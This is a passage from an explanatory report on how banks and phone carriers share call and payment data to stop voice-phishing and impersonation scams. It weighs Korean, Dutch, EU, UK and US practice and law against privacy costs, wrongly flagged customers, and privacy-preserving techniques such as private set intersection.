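The law behind these rules also lets members share information about victims' accounts, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Legislative Ground Established to More Effectively Prevent Suspicious Transactions* (2026). This could help when a gang is emptying one person's accounts at several banks. Members may use the data only to prevent voice phishing, the usual Korean term for phone fraud.

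A platform with both kinds of data can find links that a bank or carrier alone would miss. Suppose one victim reports a call from number N and a payment to account X, and another reports a call from N and a payment to account Y. Nothing in a list of accounts would connect X and Y, but because both victims were called from N, the accounts probably belong to the same gang. If a third victim then pays into Y after a call from a new number, the platform can flag that number too. This method fails if the gang changes both the number and the account for every victim, or if N is a spoofed number that unrelated gangs also display.

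The published results don't yet show what phone data adds. By the end of July 2026, banks had shared 463,000 items of information, suspended payments on 7,009 accounts and prevented an estimated 66.36 billion won in losses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*. The data came from banks, before carriers joined, although the newspaper attributes the results to cooperation between finance, telecoms and police. Just after the August change, carriers had supplied only about 100 items.

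The estimated savings equal about 5% of the record 1.26 trillion won that Koreans lost to voice phishing in 2025 (최, 2026, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야*). In the first nine months of 2026, losses fell by 57.5% and cases by 50.2% (이, 2026, *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*). Carriers were on the platform for less than two of those months, so their data can't explain most of the decline. The government was also running a wider campaign against cross-border crime. Under a separate scheme that began on June 30, financial companies had restricted 18,670 suspect accounts by November 20 (김, 2026, *신종피싱 계좌 거래정지 효과...시행 후 3개월 피해액 50% 감소*).

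South Korea still has good reason to involve the carriers. 최 reports that 94% of voice phishing cases in the first eight months of 2026 began with a call or text. Banks froze 102,307 accounts in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, but the share of stolen money that victims got back fell from 35.9% to 26.3%. Gangs often move the money to another account or into cryptocurrency before banks freeze the first one.

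The Industrial Bank of Korea also has a system closer to Scam Signal. When the bank detects a suspicious transaction, SK Telecom's software assesses the risk of voice phishing and alerts the bank and the customer, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IBK integrates SK's AI-powered antiphishing technology* (2025).

Korean estimates of prevented losses need the same scrutiny as India's. SK Telecom and the police said they had protected 643 people in three months by tracing malicious phone apps, and estimated that at that rate they would prevent 163.8 billion won in losses a year (SBS Star's *SKT and National Police Agency Use AI to Block Voice Phishing*). The estimate, about 64 million won per person, assumes that everyone they reached would otherwise have lost an average amount, though some might have hung up or had a payment blocked.

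### Singapore, Australia and the United States

Singapore and Australia place anti-scam duties on both banks and carriers. These duties can push each company to improve its own checks, but they don't by themselves give banks access to call data. Singapore's COSMIC platform connects banks with one another. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank and the carrier Telstra introduced a live call check called Scam Indicator in 2023 for their shared customers.

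The United States appears to have no national system that joins call and payment data in this way. One obstacle is the law. The safe harbor that lets banks warn each other about fraud covers financial institutions, so it doesn't protect a phone carrier that tells a bank about a customer's calls. Separate privacy rules limit what carriers may do with call records.

US banks also have less to gain from phone signals than British banks do. A US bank usually owes nothing when a customer authorizes the payment, so each query may cost the bank more than it saves. Damian Di Carlo of JT told ACI Worldwide that Britain's refund rule brought banks and carriers together by giving banks a financial reason to pay for signals they had little incentive to buy before. He sells the service, but his account fits British banks' other responses to the rule.

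A live check needs data only from the victim's own carrier, while a national system of flagged numbers might need reports from thousands of carriers. Three companies serve most American mobile customers, so the number of US carriers is a weaker excuse for not running live checks. If its customers consented, a large bank could make an agreement with one of the three, as the Industrial Bank of Korea did with SK Telecom.

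Carriers may also need persuading. The GSMA expected Scam Signal to start in South Africa in the summer of 2025, and organizations promoting the service have urged mobile operators there to adopt it quickly. Creamer Media's *SA telcos urged to adopt new “Scam Signal” solution* reports that one operator has enabled it and banks have begun testing it.

### Where the call and the payment don't meet

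Case B suits a live call check well if the parent takes the call on the mobile number the bank has on file. A mobile operator may have no record of a call to a landline. The supposed kidnapper may demand money within three minutes, so a bank that checks only for calls of 25 minutes or more would miss the scam.

If the scam call ended an hour before the payment, the operator could report only a recent call, which is weaker evidence than a call in progress. Suppose 60% of phone scam victims and 1% of honest customers are on a call when they pay, while 80% of victims and 20% of honest customers have received a call in the past two hours. A call in progress would multiply the odds of a scam by 60, but a recent call would multiply them by only four. A gang could exploit this by telling victims to hang up and pay later. But a victim who has hung up can phone the relative whose voice was cloned,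 so the gang would lose much of its control over the victim.

An easier way for scammers to avoid the mobile operator's call records is to call through a messaging app. Telefónica says its service monitors messaging apps too, but it doesn't explain how, and an operator normally sees these calls only as a stream of data. The bank's app might be able to detect that the phone is on a call, if the operating system allows it. Flagged numbers are still useful when a messaging account is registered to a phone number. In India, people can report WhatsApp messages and ordinary calls to the same government portal.

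When the victim pays in cash, there is no recipient's number to check, but a bank could still ask the phone carrier whether the customer is on a call when they request a large withdrawal. The woman in Ohio who said she was buying a boat had left the scammer on hold for 40 minutes on the phone in her car. If that was an ordinary mobile call, the check would have shown it, and the branch manager would have had evidence against the boat story before asking any questions. In Case A, the grandparent may have taken the call on a landline and hung up before driving to the bank. If so, the check would have found no active call, and the teller would have had to rely on the conversation alone.

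Flagged phone numbers are also less useful where customers pay to an account number, as in most bank transfers. The receiving bank can check a customer's phone number when the customer opens an account, one of the uses the Indian government describes. But a gang can call victims from one number and register the mule account with another, so reports about the calling number may not expose the account.

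In a combined query, the bank would ask the customer's carrier whether the customer has just spoken to a number that other people have reported, and the carrier would answer yes or no without revealing the number. The call would link the customer to earlier victims even if the gang had opened a new account for the payment. The query would fail if the gang also changed its calling number each time.

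In Case C, the receiving account is abroad, and the clerk's bank may have no phone number for its owner. Telefónica suggests checking the phone of a company's finance chief before an urgent transfer, and calling back to confirm it if there are signs of a scam. That could stop the $400,000 wire if the clerk took the call on a mobile phone whose number the bank has. A clerk at a desk is more likely to use the company's internal phone system, which the mobile operator can't see.

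## Privacy costs and wrongly flagged customers

When a bank asks a carrier whether a customer is on the phone, the carrier can infer that the customer is making a payment the bank considers risky. Most of these customers are not being defrauded, but they still lose some privacy.

Suppose a woman of 78 sends $6,000 to a nephew she has never paid before, while her sister is on the phone. She could be harmed in four ways. The bank and the carrier each learn something about her that they didn't know. The carrier might later use the bank's queries for something other than fraud, such as deciding whom to offer a loan. The bank might file a report about her that she never hears of and so can't contest. It might also freeze or close her account, leaving her unable to pay her rent. Encryption can reduce the disclosure, and the law can limit later uses, but a customer who is secretly reported or loses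 her account needs notice and a way to appeal.

### Who learns what

| Means | Who learns what | Main risk to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Teller's questions | The teller hears what the money is for, and colleagues may read it in the account notes | Embarrassment |
| Call to a relative | The relative learns that the customer is moving money | The relative may be the thief |
| Suspicious activity report | The Treasury, and agencies that search its database, get the customer's name and the bank's suspicion | A lasting record the customer can't see |
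| Call records | The carrier already has them, but a company that scores calls may get them too | Use for other purposes |
| Call audio | Software processes what both people say, and its operator may get the audio | Exposure of the other person on the call |
| Pooled account data | An operator can follow payments across banks, and each bank gets a score or alert | Refusal by several banks at once |
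| Live call check | The bank learns about a call, and the carrier learns of the bank's query | A delayed payment |

A teller's questions intrude least on privacy, because the customer knows about them and can answer. Calling a relative is riskier, because the relative may be the one taking the money, as staff suspected in most of the cases they stopped in the BankSafe pilot. The Model Act therefore forbids securities firms to notify a contact they suspect. A customer may also want to keep a legitimate payment, such as a lawyer's fee for changing her will, secret from her daughter. The bank can limit what it discloses by asking the daughter to phone her mother and not mentioning an amount.

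### What US law allows

American law gives bank customers little protection against disclosures meant to prevent fraud. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records. Congress then passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies get these records but doesn't stop banks from filing suspicious activity reports. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lets customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies, but not of sharing to prevent fraud.

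The woman in the example therefore can't stop her bank from reporting her, and federal law largely protects the bank from a lawsuit over the report. If her bank warns another bank under section 314(b), the second bank may use the information only against money laundering and the fraud behind it, according to Pape. However, the regulations let that bank consider the warning when deciding whether to keep her as a customer. She could sue over a wrongful disclosure only if she found out about it.

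Carriers face a stricter rule under Section 222 of the Communications Act, which requires them to keep data about a customer's calls confidential unless the customer agrees or an exception applies. One exception covers fraudulent use of the phone service. It would let a carrier investigate a customer who spoofs numbers, but it is less clear that it would let the carrier tell a bank about a victim's call. A bank could avoid this doubt by asking customers in its app to consent to the sharing.

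Call audio has the strongest legal protection. Federal wiretap law generally allows software to listen if one person on the call consents. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential calls. A grandparent who turns on a scam detector consents for themselves, but not for a friend who calls about her divorce. The intrusion is smaller if the software analyzes the audio on the phone itself and then deletes it.

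### What EU and UK law allows

In the European Union and Britain, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, recognizes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The use must still be necessary, and the customer's rights must not outweigh the company's interest. A company also can't normally reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, so a carrier couldn't use a bank's fraud queries to build a marketing list. Separate rules protect the confidentiality of calls and call records.

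Customers can also contest a decision that software makes alone, and have a person review it, if the effects are as serious as losing a bank account. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud consortium whose members refuse nearly everyone with a high fraud score. Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions in 2025 but kept the right to human review.

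These rights are weakest when a bank suspects a customer without saying so. The bank can usually withhold information that would alert a criminal, so it may tell an innocent customer as little as it tells a money mule.

### The Dutch banks' joint monitoring company

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN Amro, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) tested the limits of these rules by founding Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to search their pooled transactions for money laundering that no single bank could see. *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022), published by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes the method.

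Each bank replaced names, account numbers and other identifiers with scrambled codes before sending its data. All five used the same secret keys, so an account number got the same code at every bank. TMNL could then follow money from bank to bank without knowing whose it was. When it found an unusual pattern, it told each bank which of its own customers were involved. The bank turned the code back into a name, investigated, and decided whether to report the customer to the Dutch financial intelligence unit.

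TMNL analyzed only business customers. It still treated all its data as personal, because some of it could be about individuals.

By July 2022, TMNL had about 70 employees and had sent banks around 2,000 alerts, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as i-AML's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes*. Some alerts led to reports and then to further investigation by the authorities. In an early pilot, TMNL and the authorities mapped a complex laundering network in two days instead of three weeks. GCFFC's *Lessons in Private-Private Financial Information Sharing to Detect and Disrupt Crime* credits TMNL with time savings of 85%. That figure may largely reflect the same pilot, since cutting three weeks (15 working days) to two days saves 87%.

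These results don't show how many alerts were right. TMNL's chief executive said in 2022 that it had no outcome measures yet. In an interview for Uffing's 2025 master's thesis, *Between privacy and protection*, an expert said that the banks receiving the alerts weren't always convinced, and that TMNL had not fully demonstrated its value. The expert also said that banks had to filter their data before sharing it, which made the system less effective. The privacy limits thus also made it hard to learn whether a larger system would have justified the loss of privacy.

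A British pilot, TriBank, gives some idea of the errors to expect. It pooled a year of scrambled transactions by small and medium-sized businesses at three banks. According to FATF, software automatically found large, complex clusters of accounts, but the banks could explain the activity in a number of cases when they investigated.

A Dutch government bill would have allowed banks to pool the transactions of all customers, except payments under €100 between private individuals. The pool would still have included much of what people pay their landlords, doctors and relatives.

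Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy authority, said the plan to screen payments for money laundering was mass surveillance. It compared the system to frisking every payment and passing on what turned up, even though only a small share of payments have any link to money laundering. It said nobody could rule out the system being used for other purposes later. It also warned that people classed as high risk might find no bank willing to take them, with a slow and expensive court case as their only remedy. The authority objected, too, that the government hadn't addressed the risk of discrimination. Payments such as a donation to a mosque or dues to a political party can reveal a customer's religion or politics, even if the bank isn't looking for this.

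The EDPB (2023), the board of European privacy authorities, raised similar objections when EU governments proposed data sharing in a new anti-money-laundering law. It argued that fighting crime is essentially a public task and that nobody had assessed whether the sharing would help. The governments had added these provisions after the European Commission's original proposal, so the Commission's impact assessment didn't cover them.

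The frisking comparison leaves out that Dutch banks already have to monitor every transaction, from one cent upward. Pooling would still have added a serious new cost, because an operator could have followed almost everyone's larger payments in one place.

EU legislators kept a provision for sharing but narrowed it. A Dutch government comparison, *verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, shows the main difference. The Dutch bill covered all customers, while the EU law covers those with a higher risk and those about whom a bank needs more information to judge the risk. The law is due to apply from July 2027. Its Article 75, the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), adds several safeguards:

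- Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts work.
- Members must record every exchange of information.
- A bank can't act against a customer on shared information that it hasn't assessed itself.
- If shared information contributes to a refusal or closure, the bank's records must mention where it came from.

The Netherlands wanted to let each country choose its own scope. *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (Van der Lee and Van Weyenberg, 2024), an exchange between a member of parliament and the finance minister, explains why this failed. The European Parliament wanted uniform rules, and the Commission feared that financial companies would move to the most permissive country. No other government explicitly asked to keep the choice.

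The minister said TMNL could continue if it met the new law's requirements. But the law requires some sign of risk first, and TMNL looked for risks that no bank had noticed yet. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind the company down and explore a model that would comply.

A Dutch foundation, Human Rights in Finance, argues that TMNL was always illegal because national law forbids banks to outsource transaction monitoring. The banks said TMNL's work supplemented their own monitoring. L33tz reports in *Human Rights in Finance Sues Dutch Central Bank Over AML* that the foundation asked for TMNL's data and algorithms to be deleted and sued the Dutch central bank for not enforcing the law. The foundation's chairman says the central bank sees no need to act now that TMNL has closed, but he argues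 that the closure doesn't excuse the alleged past violations.

TMNL would not have helped the parent in Case B. It left out personal accounts, and its pilot analyzed a year of transactions in a single batch, though the banks hoped to get closer to real time (ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*). The EU law may suit scam detection better than it suited TMNL, because once a victim complains about a mule account, the account shows the sign of risk the law requires. But a pooled model that searches everyone's payments before any complaint has the same legal problem as TMNL.

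### Wrong flags and how customers can correct them

Figures from Dutch banks suggest that ordinary monitoring affects many innocent people. *Wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, a paper by the Dutch banking association (NVB), reports that 95% of the millions of alerts banks get each year are false alarms. In 2021, banks reported about 263,000 unusual transactions, and the financial intelligence unit declared about 47,000 (18%) of them suspicious. The NVB considers the other reports needless. In a later paper, it adds that investigators already knew 90% of the people and companies behind the suspicious transactions. Reports by banks rose to more than 530,000 in 2024 (NVB).

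The share of suspicious transactions is low partly because Dutch law requires banks to report unusual transactions, including some simply because they exceed a certain amount. The intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious. The figures don't show how many of these customers lost access to their money.

The association used these figures to argue for pooling data, because shared data can also clear people. It describes a market trader who has accounts at two banks and always deposits cash at the first. When the machine there is out of order, he deposits cash at the second bank, which questions him because he has never done so there before. With pooled data, the deposit would look normal. The association has an interest in the argument, but the example is plausible.

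A false alarm does the customer little harm if an analyst dismisses it. But if the bank freezes the account, the customer may be unable to receive wages, pay rent or buy food. If the bank closes the account and other banks can see why, the customer may struggle to open another. The Financial Action Task Force generally supports information sharing, but the European Data Protection Board cites its warning that sharing could encourage banks to drop customers instead of managing the risk they pose.

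Complaints are a poor measure of how many customers are wrongly flagged. A customer whose account is closed without explanation can't tell whether they were wrongly flagged for fraud or the closure was a business decision, and may not know there is anything to dispute. A successful complaint also doesn't prove that the customer was innocent. In the New Zealand case, a money mule took the money after the ombudsman unfroze the account.

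In the United States, the best way for wrongly flagged customers to correct their records is through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a bank refuses to open an account because of a report from a company that collects data on consumers, the bank must name that company. The customer can then get a copy of the report and dispute it, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate. The law may not cover a warning that one bank gives another directly.

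British customers can complain to their bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since April 2026, banks there have generally had to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing a newly opened account. The rule has exceptions for suspected crime, which cover many of the customers a fraud system wrongly flags.

A Dutch fraud register dating from 1997 offers stronger protection. According to FATF, a financial institution may list a person only if it has enough evidence for a criminal complaint. Other institutions that search the register learn only whether there is a match. Staff at both institutions must then check that they have the right person, and nobody may refuse a customer because of the match alone. The institution must normally tell people that it has listed them. They can inspect the entry and object to it, usually get a reasoned reply within a month, and can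 take a dispute to a complaints body, the privacy authority or a court. Entries last no more than eight years, and institutions have promised to keep providing listed people with basic services such as a simple bank account.

These checks are too slow to stop an instant payment. But a bank doesn't need the same evidence for every response. Weak evidence can justify holding one payment for a few hours, while a record that stays on a customer's file for years should require strong evidence, notice and a right of appeal.

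### Older customers' right to spend unwisely

An 80-year-old is entitled to give $9,000 of her own money to a church, a new partner or a grandson who gambles, even if her bank or her children think it foolish. Under the law in England and Wales, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone lacks the mental capacity to decide.

The grandparent in Case A, by contrast, wants to get their grandson out of jail, and he isn't in jail, so stopping the payment serves their own aim. Whether the bank should intervene depends on whether the customer knows the relevant facts, which the bank can often find out by helping them call the grandson on his usual number. If the grandson does need bail and the grandparent still wants to pay, the bank has no good reason to refuse.

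Romance scams are a harder case, because a customer may accept some risk that the other person is lying. A short delay still leaves the decision with the customer, but an order that blocks the account for months takes it away. Singapore's police therefore have good reason to treat such orders as a last resort.

Banks can also treat old age as a reason for suspicion. Suppose two in 10,000 large withdrawals by customers over 75 are for scammers, compared with one in 10,000 by younger customers. The older customers' risk is double, but 9,998 of every 10,000 withdrawals they make are for honest reasons. If tellers question all the older customers and none of the younger ones, older people lose privacy mainly because other people are being scammed.

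Using age to detect fraud can also make customers look like criminals rather than victims. OCBC's model for detecting money mules, for example, flagged older customers more often. A bank could test whether such a model still works without age, and compare how often it wrongly flags each age group. When a customer may be a victim, their story, their urgency and an unknown person on the phone are better reasons to question them than their age. These signs would also help protect younger people, who may include the clerk in Case C.

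### What scrambling and encryption can hide

Companies can use several techniques to compare data while revealing less of it.

The simplest way to disguise phone numbers is a hash, a formula that turns each number into a string of characters. The same number always gives the same string, so a bank and a carrier can compare strings instead of numbers. Although nobody can run the formula backward, anyone can recover the numbers by hashing every possible one and looking for matches. There are at most about 6.4 billion valid ten-digit US numbers, and a single graphics card can compute billions of common hashes a second, so it could match every string to its number within seconds.

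A secret key prevents this, because an outsider can't compute the strings without it. TMNL used this method. But anyone who has the key can still guess the numbers, and someone without it may still be able to identify people from the payment data. Suppose an analyst knows that a bakery paid €2,315.40 in rent on March 1 and €1,987.15 to a flour mill two days later. If only one scrambled account made both payments, the analyst has found the bakery's account and can read all its other payments.

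Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Suppose a bank has two callback numbers from defrauded customers, and a carrier has two numbers that people have complained about. A public formula turns the bank's numbers into the codes 2 and 3, and the carrier's into 3 and 16. The bank chooses 3 as its secret number, and the carrier chooses 5. After each calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

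1. The bank raises its codes to the power of 3 and sends the carrier the results, 8 and 4.
2. The carrier raises these to the power of 5 and returns 16 and 12, in the same order.
3. The carrier raises its own codes to the power of 5 and sends the bank 13 and 6.
4. The bank raises these to the power of 3 and gets 12 and 9.

The number 12 appears in both final lists, so the bank's second callback number is also on the carrier's list. The method works because the two powers can be applied in either order, so (3³)⁵ equals (3⁵)³. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work out the other's secret. The bank learns which of its numbers match and how long the carrier's list is, while the carrier learns only how many numbers the bank checked. But if the bank could check millions of numbers, it could reconstruct much of the carrier's list, so the carrier has to limit how many the bank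 can check.

Federated learning also lets banks train a shared model without moving their customers' data. Each bank trains the model on its own records and sends only the adjusted settings to a central operator. Suppose Bank A has 1,000 cases and finds that a newly opened account should add 0.8 to the risk score, while Bank B has 3,000 cases and gets 0.4. The operator weights the results by the number of cases and sets the shared value at 0.5.

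The settings can still reveal information about customers. If Bank A had only one new fraud case that week, the change in its settings would reflect that one customer. Banks can hide their individual results by adding random amounts that cancel out when combined. Bank A's weighted result is 800 (1,000 × 0.8) and Bank B's is 1,200. If A adds 50 and B subtracts 50, the operator receives 850 and 1,150, which still add up to 2,000. Dividing by 4,000 cases gives 0.5 as before. With only two banks, however, each can subtract its own result from the total to learn the other's.

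Dutch banks are exploring a broader method, multi-party computation, which analyzes data while leaving it with its owners. Uffing reports that the method uses a lot of energy and is hard to scale to many transactions. Privacy protections can also limit what investigators learn. For example, Project Aurora's version of federated learning missed links between money mules.

None of these methods can correct a wrong accusation. If someone falsely reports a market trader's number, the false entry will match just as reliably when encrypted. Encryption can make the mistake harder to find, because fewer people can see which entry caused the flag. The trader needs someone who can open the record, check the evidence and tell every bank that used the record what the check found.

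### The case for and against narrow sharing

Critics of financial surveillance object first to companies doing it. Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, says governments are outsourcing public tasks to companies that are unsuited to them and caught between heavy fines and their customers' privacy. A bank can be fined for missing a criminal but is seldom penalized much for troubling an honest customer, so it has a reason to report too much. The customer can't see the evidence and often can't leave, because a person needs a bank account to live normally. Critics also expect any system to be extended to other purposes. Once banks have pooled customer data to catch kidnappers' money mules, a government may want to search it for tax debts or political donations.

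Supporters of sharing data reply that criminals already exploit the gaps between banks. FinTech Global's *Why FATF says data silos are losing the fight on dirty money* reports that FATF urges governments and companies to work together more closely. In Britain, seven banks and the National Crime Agency have confirmed eight new criminal networks since starting a joint project in 2024, according to National Law Review. That is some evidence that sharing data helps find gangs, but the count doesn't show how many honest customers the project examined.

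Supporters of delaying suspicious payments and sharing information between banks have a stronger argument in the harm to victims. A parent in a kidnapping hoax can lose years of savings in an hour, while an honest customer whose payment is delayed usually gets it through the same day. The scammers have also invaded the family's privacy by copying a child's voice and studying the child's relatives. If a bank knows that an account has just received stolen money, keeping this from other banks mainly protects the thief.

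The critics' objections are much stronger against pooling everyone's payments than against a warning about one reported account. In Case B, such a warning needs only the account number, the time of the complaint and a contact at the bank. It can leave out the parent's name and the phone call, and expire unless the bank confirms the fraud. Critics can fairly answer that lists tend to grow and that some complaints are false, so the warning should lead only to a brief hold while someone checks it.

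Narrow sharing protects fewer people. In the earlier example of eight victims, a pooled model could save two more than a shared list could, but its operator has to monitor payments into every account, including those that nobody has complained about.
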